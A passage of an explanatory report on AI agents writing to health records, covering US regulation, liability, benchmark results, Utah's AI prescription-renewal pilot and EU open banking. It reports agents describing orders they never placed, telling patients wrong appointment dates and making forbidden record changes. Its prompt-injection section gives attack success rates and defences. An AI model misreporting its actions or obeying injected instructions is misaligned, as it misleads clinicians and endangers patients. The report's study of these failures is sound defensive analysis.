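The argument about abuse is plausible. A record vendor that sells its own AI assistant has an obvious reason to obstruct a competitor's, and a hospital that depends on the vendor may be reluctant to challenge it. However, ONC described the abuse as a concern and gave no count of cases. Its argument about technology is even weaker. As healthapiguy observes, systems were exchanging data in both directions long before 2024, and the law is supposed to apply equally to all technologies.

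Record vendors objected to the changes, and clinicians had given reasons for caution at the 2021 workshop. In its Federal Register proposal, ONC acknowledges that actors may worry about corrupted data and entries that land in the wrong patient's record. It answers that the other exceptions already cover these dangers. Formally, they do, but they require the hospital to identify and document a problem, perhaps for every app that requests access. A large hospital with a legal department can do this, but a practice with three doctors might accept an app it has doubts about because refusing is too much work.

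It is also unclear how many refusals the change would have affected. A hospital that wants its vendor to admit an agent can already insist, since the condition does not apply to such a request. Healthapiguy doubts that a software company with no hospital behind it has any claim under the law, although ONC's wording suggests that the agency disagrees. If healthapiguy is right, the main effects would have been to stop vendors from using the confirmation step as an excuse and to make it harder for hospitals to turn away patients' own apps.

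ONC might have dealt with the first of these through a narrower change, by setting a short deadline for confirming a hospital's request, after which the vendor must treat it as genuine. One commenter on the 2024 proposal suggested independent review of refusals and public reporting of every claim that a request was infeasible. Public reporting would at least show how often vendors refuse writes and whom they refuse, which no one debating the condition seems to know.

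ONC published its final rule on 26 October 2026 without the information-blocking changes. The rule is mostly about certification, the voluntary federal approval of record software. Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule* that it removes 14 of the 60 criteria and revises seven. ONC had proposed removing 34. The EHR Association (2026), which represents record vendors, was pleased that ONC had taken its concerns about information blocking seriously and allowed more time to consider them.

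The 2024 condition therefore remains in force, and hospitals and vendors can still use it to refuse many requests to write. The delay matters less for the definition of access, because ONC said in the proposal that the existing definitions already cover automated access and that the new wording would make this explicit. A hospital that refuses an agent access to data it would give a person, only because the agent is software, could still face a complaint.

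ONC's final rule, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), still lists moving "beyond read-only interactions" among the aims for future API requirements. For now, rights to read are growing faster than rights to write. *HHS Issues Final HIPAA Privacy Rule* (Pennic, 2026) reports that federal privacy rules issued in November give patients access to their records within 15 days and free transfers to personal health apps.

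### An order that waits for a signature

Under the arrangement in the federal guide to AI standards, an agent proposes an order and a human signs it. Hospitals could set this up as follows:

1. The agent reads the relevant parts of the record with read-only scopes.
2. It creates a draft order, which the pharmacy cannot see.
3. A clinician checks the draft against the record, then signs, edits or rejects it.
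4. If the clinician signs, the record system issues the order and stores both names, the clinician's as the signer and the agent's as the source of the draft.

This is the holding area again, with a named person responsible for each item. It protects the patient only if the agent cannot sign. An agent that runs with the doctor's own `user/` permissions might be able to sign, because the doctor can. The letters in a scope do not distinguish a proposed prescription from an actual order either. In FHIR, both are MedicationRequests, and a field inside the entry tells them apart. An agent with permission to create one may therefore be able to create the other unless the hospital's server enforces the difference.

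The clinician also has to read the draft properly. Suppose a doctor receives 80 proposed orders a day. Spending 15 seconds on each takes 20 minutes in total, but allows only a glance at the drug and the dose. Spending a minute on each takes an hour and 20 minutes, which may cancel out the time the agent saves. Most of the drafts will be fine, which makes it harder to stay alert for errors.

Showing clinicians what a draft is based on helps them check it. For risk scores, a workshop participant suggested a card listing the data a program had considered and how it had processed them. For an AI agent, the card should link to the original entries rather than to the agent's summary. If the agent has misread a kidney test, its explanation of the dose will probably repeat the mistake and still sound sensible.

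### Who pays for a wrong entry

Information-blocking law penalises a hospital for refusing data without a good reason, but it does not determine who is liable if the hospital accepts data that turn out to be wrong. That depends on privacy law, contracts and the clinician's professional duty, which apply to different parts of the problem.

The main US health privacy law, HIPAA, requires a hospital to have a contract with each "business associate", a company that handles patient information on its behalf. According to the rule text reproduced by the law firm Bricker Graydon, the contract must set out how the company may use and disclose patient information, and may not permit uses that would break the privacy rules. If the company knows that a subcontractor keeps breaching its obligations, the company must take reasonable steps to stop the breaches. The subcontractor rule could matter for AI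 agents, since the company that sells an agent may send patient data to another company that runs the model.

HIPAA mostly regulates what companies do with information, and an agent can enter a dangerous dose while using the information only for the purpose the contract allows. HIPAA also gives an injured patient no right to sue for damages. A hospital that wants to restrict an agent to drafting orders should therefore write that restriction into the contract and give the agent an access token that allows only drafting.

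Suppose an agent drafts an order for 50 milligrams of a drug instead of 5, a doctor signs it, and the patient is badly hurt. The patient would probably sue the doctor and the hospital. Under state malpractice law, the court would ask whether a reasonably careful doctor would have signed, and "the software suggested it" would probably be a weak defense for a tenfold overdose. The agent's maker could still be liable, but the doctor's signature gives the patient an easier person to sue.

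The hospital could then try to recover its loss from the agent's maker, but the amount would depend mostly on the contract. If the court awards $2 million and the contract caps the maker's liability at $200,000, the hospital or its insurer may have to bear the other $1.8 million. The stronger party can often push risk onto the weaker one. According to healthapiguy, ONC's complaints about vendors' access contracts included extreme indemnification, which makes one side cover far more of the other's losses than is reasonable. HTI-5 would have restricted such terms, but ONC put off that change too.

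Liability is less clear if an agent changes the record directly and no clinician signs the entry, as may happen in Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. A doctor who later relies on a wrong medication list may not have been careless, so the patient's lawyers would seek damages from the hospital that let the agent edit the list and the company that built the agent. The hospital and the company should agree in advance how to share the loss. The record also needs to show which entries the agent made, or they may dispute whether the agent was involved at all.

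## Tests of how reliably AI agents change records

A hospital considering whether to let an agent edit medication lists will want to know how often the agent gets an entry wrong. Researchers try to measure this by giving agents tasks in a simulated record system and scoring what they do. The best agents complete nearly all the short tasks, but in May 2026 the best of twelve models completed fewer than half of a set of long ones.

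### From 70% to 97% on short tasks

MedAgentBench, a 2025 test, has 300 tasks that doctors wrote, set in a simulated FHIR record system with 100 patients. Five of its ten task types only require the agent to look something up, such as a patient's average blood glucose. The other five can require it to write to the record, for example to enter a blood pressure, refer the patient to a specialist, or order potassium if the last test showed a low level. The agent gets one attempt at each task. A program then compares its answers with the correct ones and checks any orders against a set of rules.

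The best model at the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, completed about 70% of the tasks. It succeeded on 85% of the lookups but only 54% of the tasks that could involve a write. Gemini 1.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, completing 53% of the lookups and 71% of the tasks that could involve a write.

Those scores are now out of date, and some of the early failures occurred because the original agents had to write raw web requests and often got the syntax wrong. In *MedAgentBench v2*, Chen, Postelnik and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 ready-made tools for each operation, a calculator and clearer instructions, and it completed 91% of the tasks. With notes on its past mistakes it reached 98%, but those mistakes were on the same ten types of task. On 300 new tasks, the agent completed 88.67%.

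Newer models do about as well without such notes. In *Cura 1T*, a paper from the company Actava AI, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) report 93.7% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 94.0% for their own medical model. A version they trained specifically for this kind of work reached 97.3%. The model they started from mostly failed on writes. It often chose the right action but left out a required field or used a wrong code, so the server rejected the request. A rejected request is one of the safer failures, provided somebody notices that the order does not exist.

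### Orders that nobody saved

A score of 97% is weaker evidence that an agent prescribes reliably than it appears, because only three of the 300 original tasks require a medication order (*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, 2026). An agent that never prescribed anything could still score 99%.

The original test does not carry out the writes either. Restarting the simulated server takes about 90 seconds, so the test only checks that the request can be parsed, then returns a success message to the agent. *Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that agents sent some orders to the wrong address on the server. When the researchers sent one of these orders to the real server software, it was rejected. None of the runs that passed had this fault, so it probably did not inflate the study's scores. But because the test reports success, agents don't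 see such rejections and have no chance to correct the order.

*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) is a test that saves the agent's orders and then queries the record to check whether they are there. Its 100 tasks come from real cases in which a family doctor consulted a specialist, and they take 27 tool calls on average. The agent has to find the relevant history, decide on treatment, place the orders and write a note. GPT-5.5 did best, completing 46.3% of the tasks.

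Half of the failures were in clinical reasoning, and about a fifth were in placing orders. When the two models that Liu and colleagues examined most closely failed to place an order correctly, they usually described the correct action in the note but never created the order. This could be worse than omitting both the description and the order, because a doctor who reads that the patient has started a statin has no reason to order one, and the pharmacy never receives an order.

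Newer models may do better, but long tasks were still hard in November 2026. In *MedUIGym*, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a record system through its screens, with a mouse and keyboard. The agents struggled when a task combined reading the chart, choosing a treatment and documenting it, and letting the models reason for longer did not reliably help. Common errors included opening the wrong record. Such agents also bypass the API and its scopes, so they can probably do whatever the logged-in account allows.

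### Ten writes in a row

In τ-bench, an older customer service test, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and changes bookings or issues refunds. The agent succeeds only if the final database matches the correct one, as *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) explains. The comparison detects when an agent claims to have changed a flight without doing so, or changes the right flight but also cancels another.

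Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) also repeated each task in *τ-bench* and found that the models of the time were inconsistent. GPT-4o completed fewer than half of the tasks on a single attempt, and it succeeded on all eight attempts at fewer than a quarter of the retail tasks.

Even a low error rate matters because an institution will use an agent many times. If an agent gets 95% of its writes right and its errors are independent, the chance that ten writes in a row are all correct is about 60% (0.95^10). A clinic that gives this agent ten medication changes a day would have at least one wrong entry on about four days in ten. To make all ten changes correctly on 95% of days, the agent would need to get about 99.5% of its writes right.

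The same arithmetic helps explain why agents do so much worse on PhysicianBench than on MedAgentBench. A PhysicianBench task has about seven checkpoints, and the agent has to pass them all. An agent with a 90% chance of passing each one would complete about 48% of the tasks.

Real errors aren't independent, however. If GPT-5.5 had the same 46.3% chance of success on every PhysicianBench task, it would have succeeded in all three attempts on about 10% of them. It did so on 28%, so it was reliable on some tasks and kept failing on others. A hospital can therefore find out what the agent does reliably and allow only that. But an agent that misreads one kind of kidney test may make the same mistake with every patient who has that test, and running it again as a check may produce the same wrong answer.

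An agent can also fail differently each time it attempts the same task. Bellibatlu and colleagues ran two small models five times on identical MedAgentBench tasks. In the less consistent set-up, the model placed at least one order in 43 tasks, and in 28 of these the code, value or dose differed between runs. The scores often did not show this difference because every run was marked as a failure. They found no task in which an agent passed every run while changing what it ordered. Larger models may be more consistent, but a hospital that investigates a wrong order by running the agent again may see a different error from the one that reached the patient.

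Comparing databases relies on someone defining the correct final state, and that definition can be wrong. Princeton University's *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known faults in 24 of its 50 tasks, including wrong answers. Sierra, the company behind the test, has since corrected many tasks and added harder ones. On its newer banking test, the best 2026 result was still about 63 points short of a perfect score.

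An agent can also update a record correctly but tell people the wrong thing about it. In *PatientAgentBench* (2026), which tests agents that deal with patients, the strongest models passed 97–98% of the workflow tests. But some agents repeatedly told patients that their appointment was on 2 July when the agents had booked it for 3 July. The patient would turn up on the wrong day, and a check of the booking system would not reveal the mistake.

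### When the agent cannot tell whether a write worked

Most tests assume that the record system responds properly. Zhan, Zeng and colleagues (2026) made it fail in several ways in *MedToolFault and MedGuard*. For example, an agent sends an order and the connection times out. Sending the order again creates a duplicate if the server had already saved it, but giving up leaves the patient without the order if the server had not.

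In 60 cases where the server had saved the order, one small model created 51 duplicates with a simple rule to try again and five without the rule. With MedGuard, a layer of software between the agent and the record, it created none, because MedGuard compares the record before and after the write and repeats the order only if it is missing. But when a saved order took a while to appear in the record, all four models tested with MedGuard failed every time.

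Zhan and colleagues also counted forbidden changes to the record, and the same safeguard had very different costs for different models. These are the results for a set of faulty-system tests in which agents acted on data from outside sources:

| Model | Tasks completed, out of 732 | Forbidden changes, in the 435 tests that required an action |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B alone | 519 | 62 |
| GPT-OSS-20B with MedGuard | 726 | 0 |
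| Qwen3.5-9B alone | 481 | 12 |
| Qwen3.5-9B with MedGuard | 297 | 0 |

With MedGuard, Qwen made 12 fewer forbidden changes but completed 184 fewer tasks, about 15 for each change prevented. That might be worthwhile if the forbidden change is a tenfold overdose, but not if it is a duplicate blood test. Much of the loss was avoidable. MedGuard had replaced the server's detailed error messages with a general notice that verification had failed, so the agent kept sending the same invalid request. A hospital that blocks an agent's write should tell the agent why, at least when the reason is a missing field rather than a security rule.

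### Limits under prompt injection

None of the scores so far involve an attacker. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) tested agents with broad permissions by giving them harmless requests and adding malicious instructions to the material. It reports that the attacks succeeded in 90.55% of cases on average when agents chose their steps as they went, and in 79.05% when they planned first.

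*Twin Agent* (2026) tests a design in which one agent reads untrusted material and passes short hints to a second agent, which does the work without seeing the material. This substantially reduced successful attacks while preserving much of the agents' ability to finish their tasks. The length of the hints controls the trade-off between security and task completion. For a hospital, this design looks more practical than David C's rule, which limits the model's privileges to those of the text's author. An agent could still update a medication list from an outside letter, but only through a hint such as the name of a drug and its new dose.

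Permission limits cannot detect whether the information an agent reads is false. *Progent* (2025), a study of restricting agents' tools, left out two attacks that steer an agent towards a different but legitimate hotel, on the grounds that somebody who controls the information can falsify it and would fool a person too. That is fair, but it leaves a large gap in health care, where a letter with the wrong dose can do harm whether or not it contains hidden instructions.

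Some defences prevent too few attacks to justify how much they disrupt an agent's ordinary work. *AutoDojo* (2026) tested a filter that screens incoming text without changing the agent's permissions. With DeepSeek-v4-Pro, a standard set of attacks succeeded less than 10% of the time even without the filter. The filter reduced this to zero, but the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed fell from 89.5% to 54.4%. Attacks adapted to the filter still succeeded 8.2% of the time. A permission limit need not disrupt ordinary tasks as much, because it does not depend on detecting malicious text.

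*AutoDojo* also found that attacks work better when users leave more decisions to the agent. In banking tasks with an older model and no defence, attacks succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the action open and 13.9% when the user specified the task fully. Specific instructions also make it easier to set narrow permissions, since a bank can limit an agent to one payee only if the customer has named one.

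### What the tests leave out

These tests don't affect real patients, unlike Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals. They also use tidier records than many real ones, and clearer instructions. Chen and colleagues admit that their tasks spell out conditions that a busy doctor would expect the system to infer. When they asked their agent to stop drugs that can disturb the heart's rhythm, it cancelled one order for ondansetron, an anti-sickness drug, but missed another entered as free text without a code, like many entries in old records.

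Several people may also edit a real chart at the same time. When Zhan and colleagues added a second writer, GPT-OSS-20B failed half of the tests even with MedGuard.

The most serious omission from these tests is the time it takes to discover a mistake. In a test, a program compares the result with the correct answer as soon as the agent finishes. A hospital has no such answer to compare with. If an agent deletes a penicillin allergy from a patient's record in March, nobody may notice until somebody prescribes penicillin in November, and the hospital would count no error in the meantime. A low number of reported mistakes in an agent's first few months is therefore weak evidence that it makes few.

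### Does better accuracy weaken the case for limits?

If an agent gets 70% of its orders right, a doctor who checks 100 drafts has 30 mistakes to find. At 99%, there is only one mistake, which is easy to miss, and checking delays 99 correct orders. For routine entries that are easy to reverse, a hospital could reasonably check a sample instead of every entry.

Other limits don't reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. An agent that files blood-pressure readings works just as well without permission to delete prescriptions, so greater accuracy is no reason to grant that permission. Accuracy is also a poor guide to how an agent will behave under attack. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* found that more capable models tended to be easier to misuse, because they are better at following complicated instructions. DeepSeek-v4-Pro's resistance to standard attacks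 suggests this may be changing, but attackers can also use methods outside the standard set.

Permissions that the agent does need are harder to decide on. A hospital could repeatedly test the agent on the hospital's own records and decide on each operation separately, letting the agent write directly where it succeeds consistently and a mistake would be easy to spot. Changes to medication would be among the last operations to qualify. Even for an agent that scored 98%, Chen and colleagues recommend that it only propose starting or stopping a drug and that a doctor decide.

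## Utah's trial of AI prescription renewals

Renewing a prescription is usually a smaller decision than starting or stopping a drug, and Utah is testing whether an AI system can make it without a doctor. The system belongs to Doctronic, whose website lets people discuss symptoms with an AI and pay for a video visit with a doctor. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) announced the trial in January as the first state-approved programme in the country to let an AI system legally take part in renewal decisions. The plan is to reduce doctors' checks in stages. Seven months in, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, the trial was still in its first stage, in which a doctor approves every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.

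### What the system may renew

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets the terms of the trial. Although it is titled a draft, Doctronic, the state's AI office and the division that licenses health professionals all signed it in October 2025. Doctronic's AI may renew a prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days if a licensed provider has already prescribed the drug. It may not start a patient on a new drug or change a dose.

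The original list had 192 drugs, including statins, blood-pressure tablets, antidepressants, contraceptives and inhalers. It has no controlled substances, and Doctronic also left out all injectables. The state later removed flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms, and a headache medicine containing butalbital, so about 190 remain.

These limits are narrower than a typical scope for health records. A scope can let a program create prescriptions, but it can't easily restrict the program to 190 drugs at the dose a doctor last chose, so enforcing the limits depends largely on Doctronic's own software. About three months into the trial, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in a status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that an outside team had attacked the system and found potential vulnerabilities. The office thought harm to typical users was unlikely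 and noted that hard stops block controlled substances. Those stops limit what an attacker could obtain, but they don't prevent the system from wrongly renewing a drug on the list.

### One renewal, from identity check to pharmacy

Suppose a woman is running out of lisinopril, a blood-pressure drug on the list. Under the agreement, the renewal goes like this:

1. She opens an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company, which should stop her from collecting extra supplies through several accounts.
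2. She photographs the bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and matches the name to her identity. If it can't, it turns her away and gives her an email address for help.
3. The system checks Surescripts, a network that holds prescription and pharmacy records. If there is a newer prescription with a different dose, the case goes to a doctor licensed in Utah.
4. The AI asks why she takes the drug, whether it is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and any tests she was due to have.
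5. The AI applies clinical guidelines. It must refer her to a doctor if the case is complicated, the information conflicts or something suggests a problem with the drug. She can also ask for a doctor at any point.
6. If the AI approves, the renewal goes to her pharmacy, marked as coming from an AI system. The pharmacist can refer it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

Ordinary software can check most of the first three steps against outside evidence. The fourth depends on what the patient remembers and chooses to mention, which worried Alan Smith, chair of the state's medical board. Doctronic must log every decision, so an investigator could later see what the AI asked and how the patient answered.

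### From checking every renewal to checking a sample

The signed agreement has three stages:

- For the first 250 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal before it goes to the pharmacy.
- For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews every renewal afterwards.
- After that, doctors review 5–10% of renewals each month.

The state has since made the first stage longer. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, each group of medications now needs its own 250 filled prescriptions before it can advance, and the office must still approve the move. If the groups are the nine classes on the drug list, doctors will review at least 2,250 renewals in advance instead of 250.

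Fierce Healthcare reports that Doctronic will check only a 10% sample of renewals in the second stage and use random sampling in the third. The office's list of contract changes does not include the second-stage reduction. If the report is right, doctors would read about 100 of the next 1,000 renewals rather than all of them.

The agreement also sets no minimum score for the measures it lists, such as how often doctors agree with the AI. The office says in its FAQ that a clinical AI tool ordinarily has to reach a numerical rate of agreement before it advances. The public could more easily judge a decision to advance if the agreement stated that number.

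A doctor who reviews a renewal in advance can stop it, but one who reviews it a week later may find that the patient has been taking the wrong drug for six days. Sampling protects individual patients even less, since nobody reads most of the renewals. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals a month and one in 500 is seriously wrong. Doctors who check 5% would read 50 a month and take ten months, on average, to find a bad one. By then the AI would have issued about 20 bad renewals, though a pharmacist or patient might notice one sooner.

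### What 250 cases can prove

If doctors review 250 renewals and find no serious error, the true rate of serious errors could still plausibly be as high as about 1.2%. This estimate comes from the statistical rule of three. If each renewal has a probability *p* of a serious error, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent renewals is (1 − *p*)^*n*. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 1.2% for 250 renewals, so higher rates are unlikely.

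| Reviewed renewals with no serious error | Highest plausible error rate | What the number corresponds to |
|---|---|---|
| 28 | About 10% | One drug class, if nine classes shared the original 250 equally |
| 250 | 1.2% | One medication group under the new rule |
| 350 | 0.9% | 250, plus a 10% sample of the next 1,000 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 250, plus all of the next 1,000 |

The AI may be far safer than these limits, but the reviews would not have shown it. At 1,000 renewals a month, a rate of 1.2% would mean 12 serious errors. Doctors would need to review about 3,000 renewals without finding a serious error to bring the limit down to one in 1,000.

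The table shows why the state was right to count each group separately. Under the original rule, Doctronic could have advanced after renewing mostly statins and antihistamines, with hardly any evidence about blood thinners. The same problem can still occur within a group, since the cardiovascular class contains dozens of drugs and a few common ones could supply most of its 250 cases.

The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice the errors, that later patients resemble the early ones, and that the software stays the same. The last assumption is already doubtful. Adam Oskowitz, a co-founder of Doctronic, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more requests where it has been too cautious. That may be sensible, but the AI would then approve cases it used to send to doctors, and its earlier record wouldn't show how well it handles them. TechTarget's *Physicians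 mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports a related worry from Michelle Mello, a health law professor at Stanford, about "scope creep", in which a vendor changes a product after approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

### The first five months

In May, the state published results from the first five months. For every 1,000 requests, the percentages work out roughly as follows:

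- The AI recommended renewal in 720 cases (72%) and referred 280 to a doctor.
- The first doctor agreed with 655 of the 720 recommendations (91%) and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, in the other 65.
- A second doctor looked at those 65 and thought the AI had enough information in about 43 of them. One doctor or the other had therefore approved 97% of the recommendations.
- Of the 280 referrals, doctors thought 193 were right (69%) and 87 were too cautious.

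The reviewers were Doctronic's own doctors. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget reports the number of real cases, although Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The precision of the agreement rate depends on that number. If the AI made only 72 recommendations, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 82% to 96%. With 720, the range would be 89% to 93%.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor because a second doctor reviewed only the cases where the first had hesitated, so the second review could raise the score but not lower it. If second doctors had also reviewed the approvals and questioned 9% of them, both doctors would have approved only about 83% of the recommendations. The 91% figure is a fairer measure of how often a reviewing doctor would accept the AI's decision.

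Doctors disagree with one another, so a doctor's disagreement with the AI doesn't prove that the AI was wrong. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as with each other.

According to the same slides, the disagreements generally carried mild risks. But the reviewers judged each renewal on what the AI had gathered. If a patient left out a problem, two doctors could easily both miss it and therefore agree.

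### The medical board's call for suspension

The state's medical board learned of the trial only after it had started. On 20 April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the trial's immediate suspension in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical decision about doses, side effects, interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who renew without one may stay on unsuitable treatment for months or years.

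The next day, the state refused to suspend the trial. Officials replied in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that several medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. They also promised not to begin the second stage until the first had proved consistently safe. This was a good answer to the demand for immediate suspension, but it didn't settle whether the AI should ever renew prescriptions on its own, which is the question the trial is meant to answer.

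Officials also complained that the board had written its letter outside a public meeting. The board unanimously ratified the letter at a public meeting in May, according to its minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026). It now has a working group that meets regularly with the AI office to discuss proposed trials.

Other critics share the board's view. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, told the state that renewals are not an administrative task that is safe to automate. John Whyte, who heads the American Medical Association, told Fortune (2026) that clinical decisions without proper physician oversight put patients at risk.

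The best defense of the trial is that ordinary renewals often get little attention too. A doctor covering for a colleague may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests. Patients who can't get a renewal may also stop taking a drug they need. These are good reasons to run a trial, but the state acknowledged in its status report that it had no robust evidence of benefits yet, because most measurements of benefits come in later stages.

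### Renewing a drug without seeing the health record

Doctronic's AI can renew a prescription without access to the patient's full medical record. Surescripts shows what doctors prescribed and pharmacies dispensed, but a full record may also contain kidney tests, blood pressures, new diagnoses and the reason a doctor stopped a drug. Lisinopril, for example, can harm a fetus. If the woman taking it has become pregnant, her doctor may have recorded the pregnancy in her notes, but her old prescription could still look active on Surescripts.

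Limiting what the AI can read makes its write access more dangerous, because it needs the information to renew prescriptions safely. This differs from the usual case, where the principle of least privilege favours giving a program less to read.

In a memo of 6 May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy (2026) considered three options:

| Option | What happens before a renewal |
|---|---|
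| A | Doctronic must obtain the patient's record, or the patient must accept a free remote appointment that creates one |
| B | Doctronic recommends these steps, but the patient may decline and give a reason |
| C | Nothing changes |

The office chose B. It worried that A would exclude people who most need the service, since about 22% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider. It also pointed out that a Utah pharmacist can already give an emergency refill without the prescriber's approval or a full record. The memo concedes that this comparison is imperfect. A pharmacist may know the patient and can talk to them in person, and a patient's history matters most in long-term illness.

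The office's other main argument, which is weaker, is that the drug list already excludes the medicines for which a record would matter most, including those that need routine laboratory tests. But the memo gives metformin and statins, which are both on the list, as examples of drugs for which test results are relevant. It also proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory results on file before it renews the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic.

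Deciding drug by drug would be more consistent. The AI could renew an antihistamine without the record, but for a drug whose safety depends on test results, it would need those results or a doctor's approval. The memo's special rules partly do this. The state's slides list better record requirements among the changes to the trial, but the FAQ doesn't list them among the contract changes, so it is unclear whether Option B is binding.

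### Who is responsible for a wrong renewal

Under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for letting an unlicensed AI authorise renewals, provided the company follows its terms. It also promises not to discipline a doctor merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal, if the doctor relied on the AI and had no direct contact with the patient.

Patients keep the right to sue. Doctronic must cover any losses that the AI office and the licensing division suffer because of its work. The state can end the agreement at any time, for any reason.

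Every prescription carries a licensed doctor's name. When an agent drafts an order and a doctor signs it, the name should mean that the doctor has read the order. In the later stages of Utah's trial, it may mean only that the doctor approved the AI's general protocol. The AI office says in its FAQ that licensing standards for these doctors are "untouched", which is hard to reconcile with the division's promise not to enforce some of them.

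The signed agreement has no insurance clause, but the office now requires companies either to carry malpractice insurance that covers the AI or to insure themselves. Doctronic says it has such a policy, according to Marketplace's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI* (2026). A patient with a claim against a self-insured company can be paid only if the company has enough money.

Doctronic's terms of service were a more immediate problem. In its May memo, the AI office cited one clause stating that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and another limiting each claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. A patient who had a stroke after a wrong renewal might have had to persuade a court to disregard both. The office proposed deleting the first clause and lifting the limit on claims over renewals, and it now states in its FAQ that companies may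 not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm. Even so, Mello told Marketplace that courts have not decided whether the company behind an AI bears the same responsibility as a doctor who signs a prescription.

Utah can't waive federal law. The Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reported in July that federal law technically doesn't allow AI programs to handle prescriptions either, but that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had signalled it didn't plan to intervene. That gives Doctronic less security than formal approval would, because the FDA could still decide to intervene.

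### From renewals to first prescriptions

Utah expanded its experiment in the autumn, before Doctronic's AI was known to have renewed any prescription on its own. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) describes a trial in which an AI system from Nolla Health issues first prescriptions for acne. A doctor approves each prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 500, the AI prescribes alone and a doctor reviews its decisions daily. After that, doctors check a weekly sample.

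By the rule of three, if 100 cases produced no serious errors, the serious error rate could still be as high as 3%, compared with 1.2% for one of Doctronic's medication groups. Nolla's AI also makes a bigger decision, because it starts a treatment. But it can choose only from approved treatment plans, offers only creams and other topical drugs, and doesn't treat severe acne. A wrong acne cream will usually do less damage than a wrong blood thinner, so it is reasonable to ask for less evidence.

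Two other companies, Legion Health and August AI, have agreements to renew prescriptions, although August AI had not started by early October. Sara Gerke, a law professor at the University of Illinois, asked whether Nolla's system is a medical device that needs the FDA's permission, which a state can't decide by agreement.

The state has also started an independent evaluation of Doctronic's data, and outside evaluators will review new proposals on clinical and technical grounds. No results from the evaluation seem to be public yet. Doctronic's first term ran until October 2026, and it is unclear whether the state has extended it.

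## European open banking: separate licences for seeing accounts and starting payments

Doctronic needed a special agreement with Utah before its AI could renew a prescription, but European banking has had general rules for outside software since 2018. Anyone with an online payment account can let an outside company read it or start payments from it, and the bank cannot require a contract with that company first. These rules come from the second Payment Services Directive (PSD2), *Directive (EU) 2015/2366 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2015), which treats reading accounts and starting payments as separate businesses.

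### Two kinds of permission

An account information service collects data from a customer's accounts and shows them in one place, as a budgeting app does. A payment initiation service sends a payment order to the customer's bank at the customer's request (Article 4). Some online shops use one so that customers can pay by bank transfer instead of by card. A company may offer both services, but the requirements for a company that offers only one are quite different:

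| | Account information | Payment initiation |
|---|---|---|
| Permission | Registration (Article 33) | Full authorisation as a payment institution (Article 11) |
| Minimum capital | None | €50,000 (Article 7) |
| What the insurance must cover | Unauthorised or fraudulent access to account data, or use of them (Article 5) | Money owed for unauthorised, failed or late payments (Article 5) |
| Permitted data | Accounts the customer has chosen (Article 67) | What the payment service needs (Article 66) |
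| Permitted use | The information service the customer requested | The payment service the customer requested |

Initiators have a low capital requirement because they are not allowed to hold customers' money. Under one of PSD2's three calculation methods, a company that carries out €10 million of payments a month itself would need about €325,000 of its own funds. An initiator that starts the same payments needs €50,000, and this amount does not rise with payment volume.

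An initiator can still cause losses far above €50,000, so its insurance (or a comparable guarantee) matters more than its capital. In its guidelines on the minimum cover, the European Banking Authority must take into account the value of the payments an initiator starts or, for an information service, the number of its clients.

The limits on use also cover what a company does with data it already has, which an OAuth scope cannot control. Under Article 66, a payment initiator that sees a customer pay a gym may not use that fact to sell her health insurance.

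### The bank still makes the ledger entry

Even an initiator only sends the bank an instruction and does not write to its ledger. The bank checks the instruction, debits the account and sends the money. A doctor can reject an agent's draft order as unwise, but a bank has much less discretion. If the customer has authorised the payment and it meets the conditions in her account contract, the bank must carry it out unless another law forbids it (Article 79).

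A bank may block a reader or initiator only for objective, documented reasons related to unauthorised or fraudulent access by that company, and it must report the case to the regulator immediately (Article 68). Since the bank needs evidence, it probably could not block a licensed initiator merely because an AI agent had chosen the payment. An American hospital, by contrast, can refuse many requests to write to its records without showing that the app is dangerous.

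Under Article 80 of PSD2, a customer who has consented to an initiator starting a payment cannot revoke the order unless the payee and the payment companies agree. For ordinary payments, PSD2 has no equivalent of Railway's 48-hour delay and relies on strict approval beforehand and refunds afterwards.

### One payment, from consent to debit

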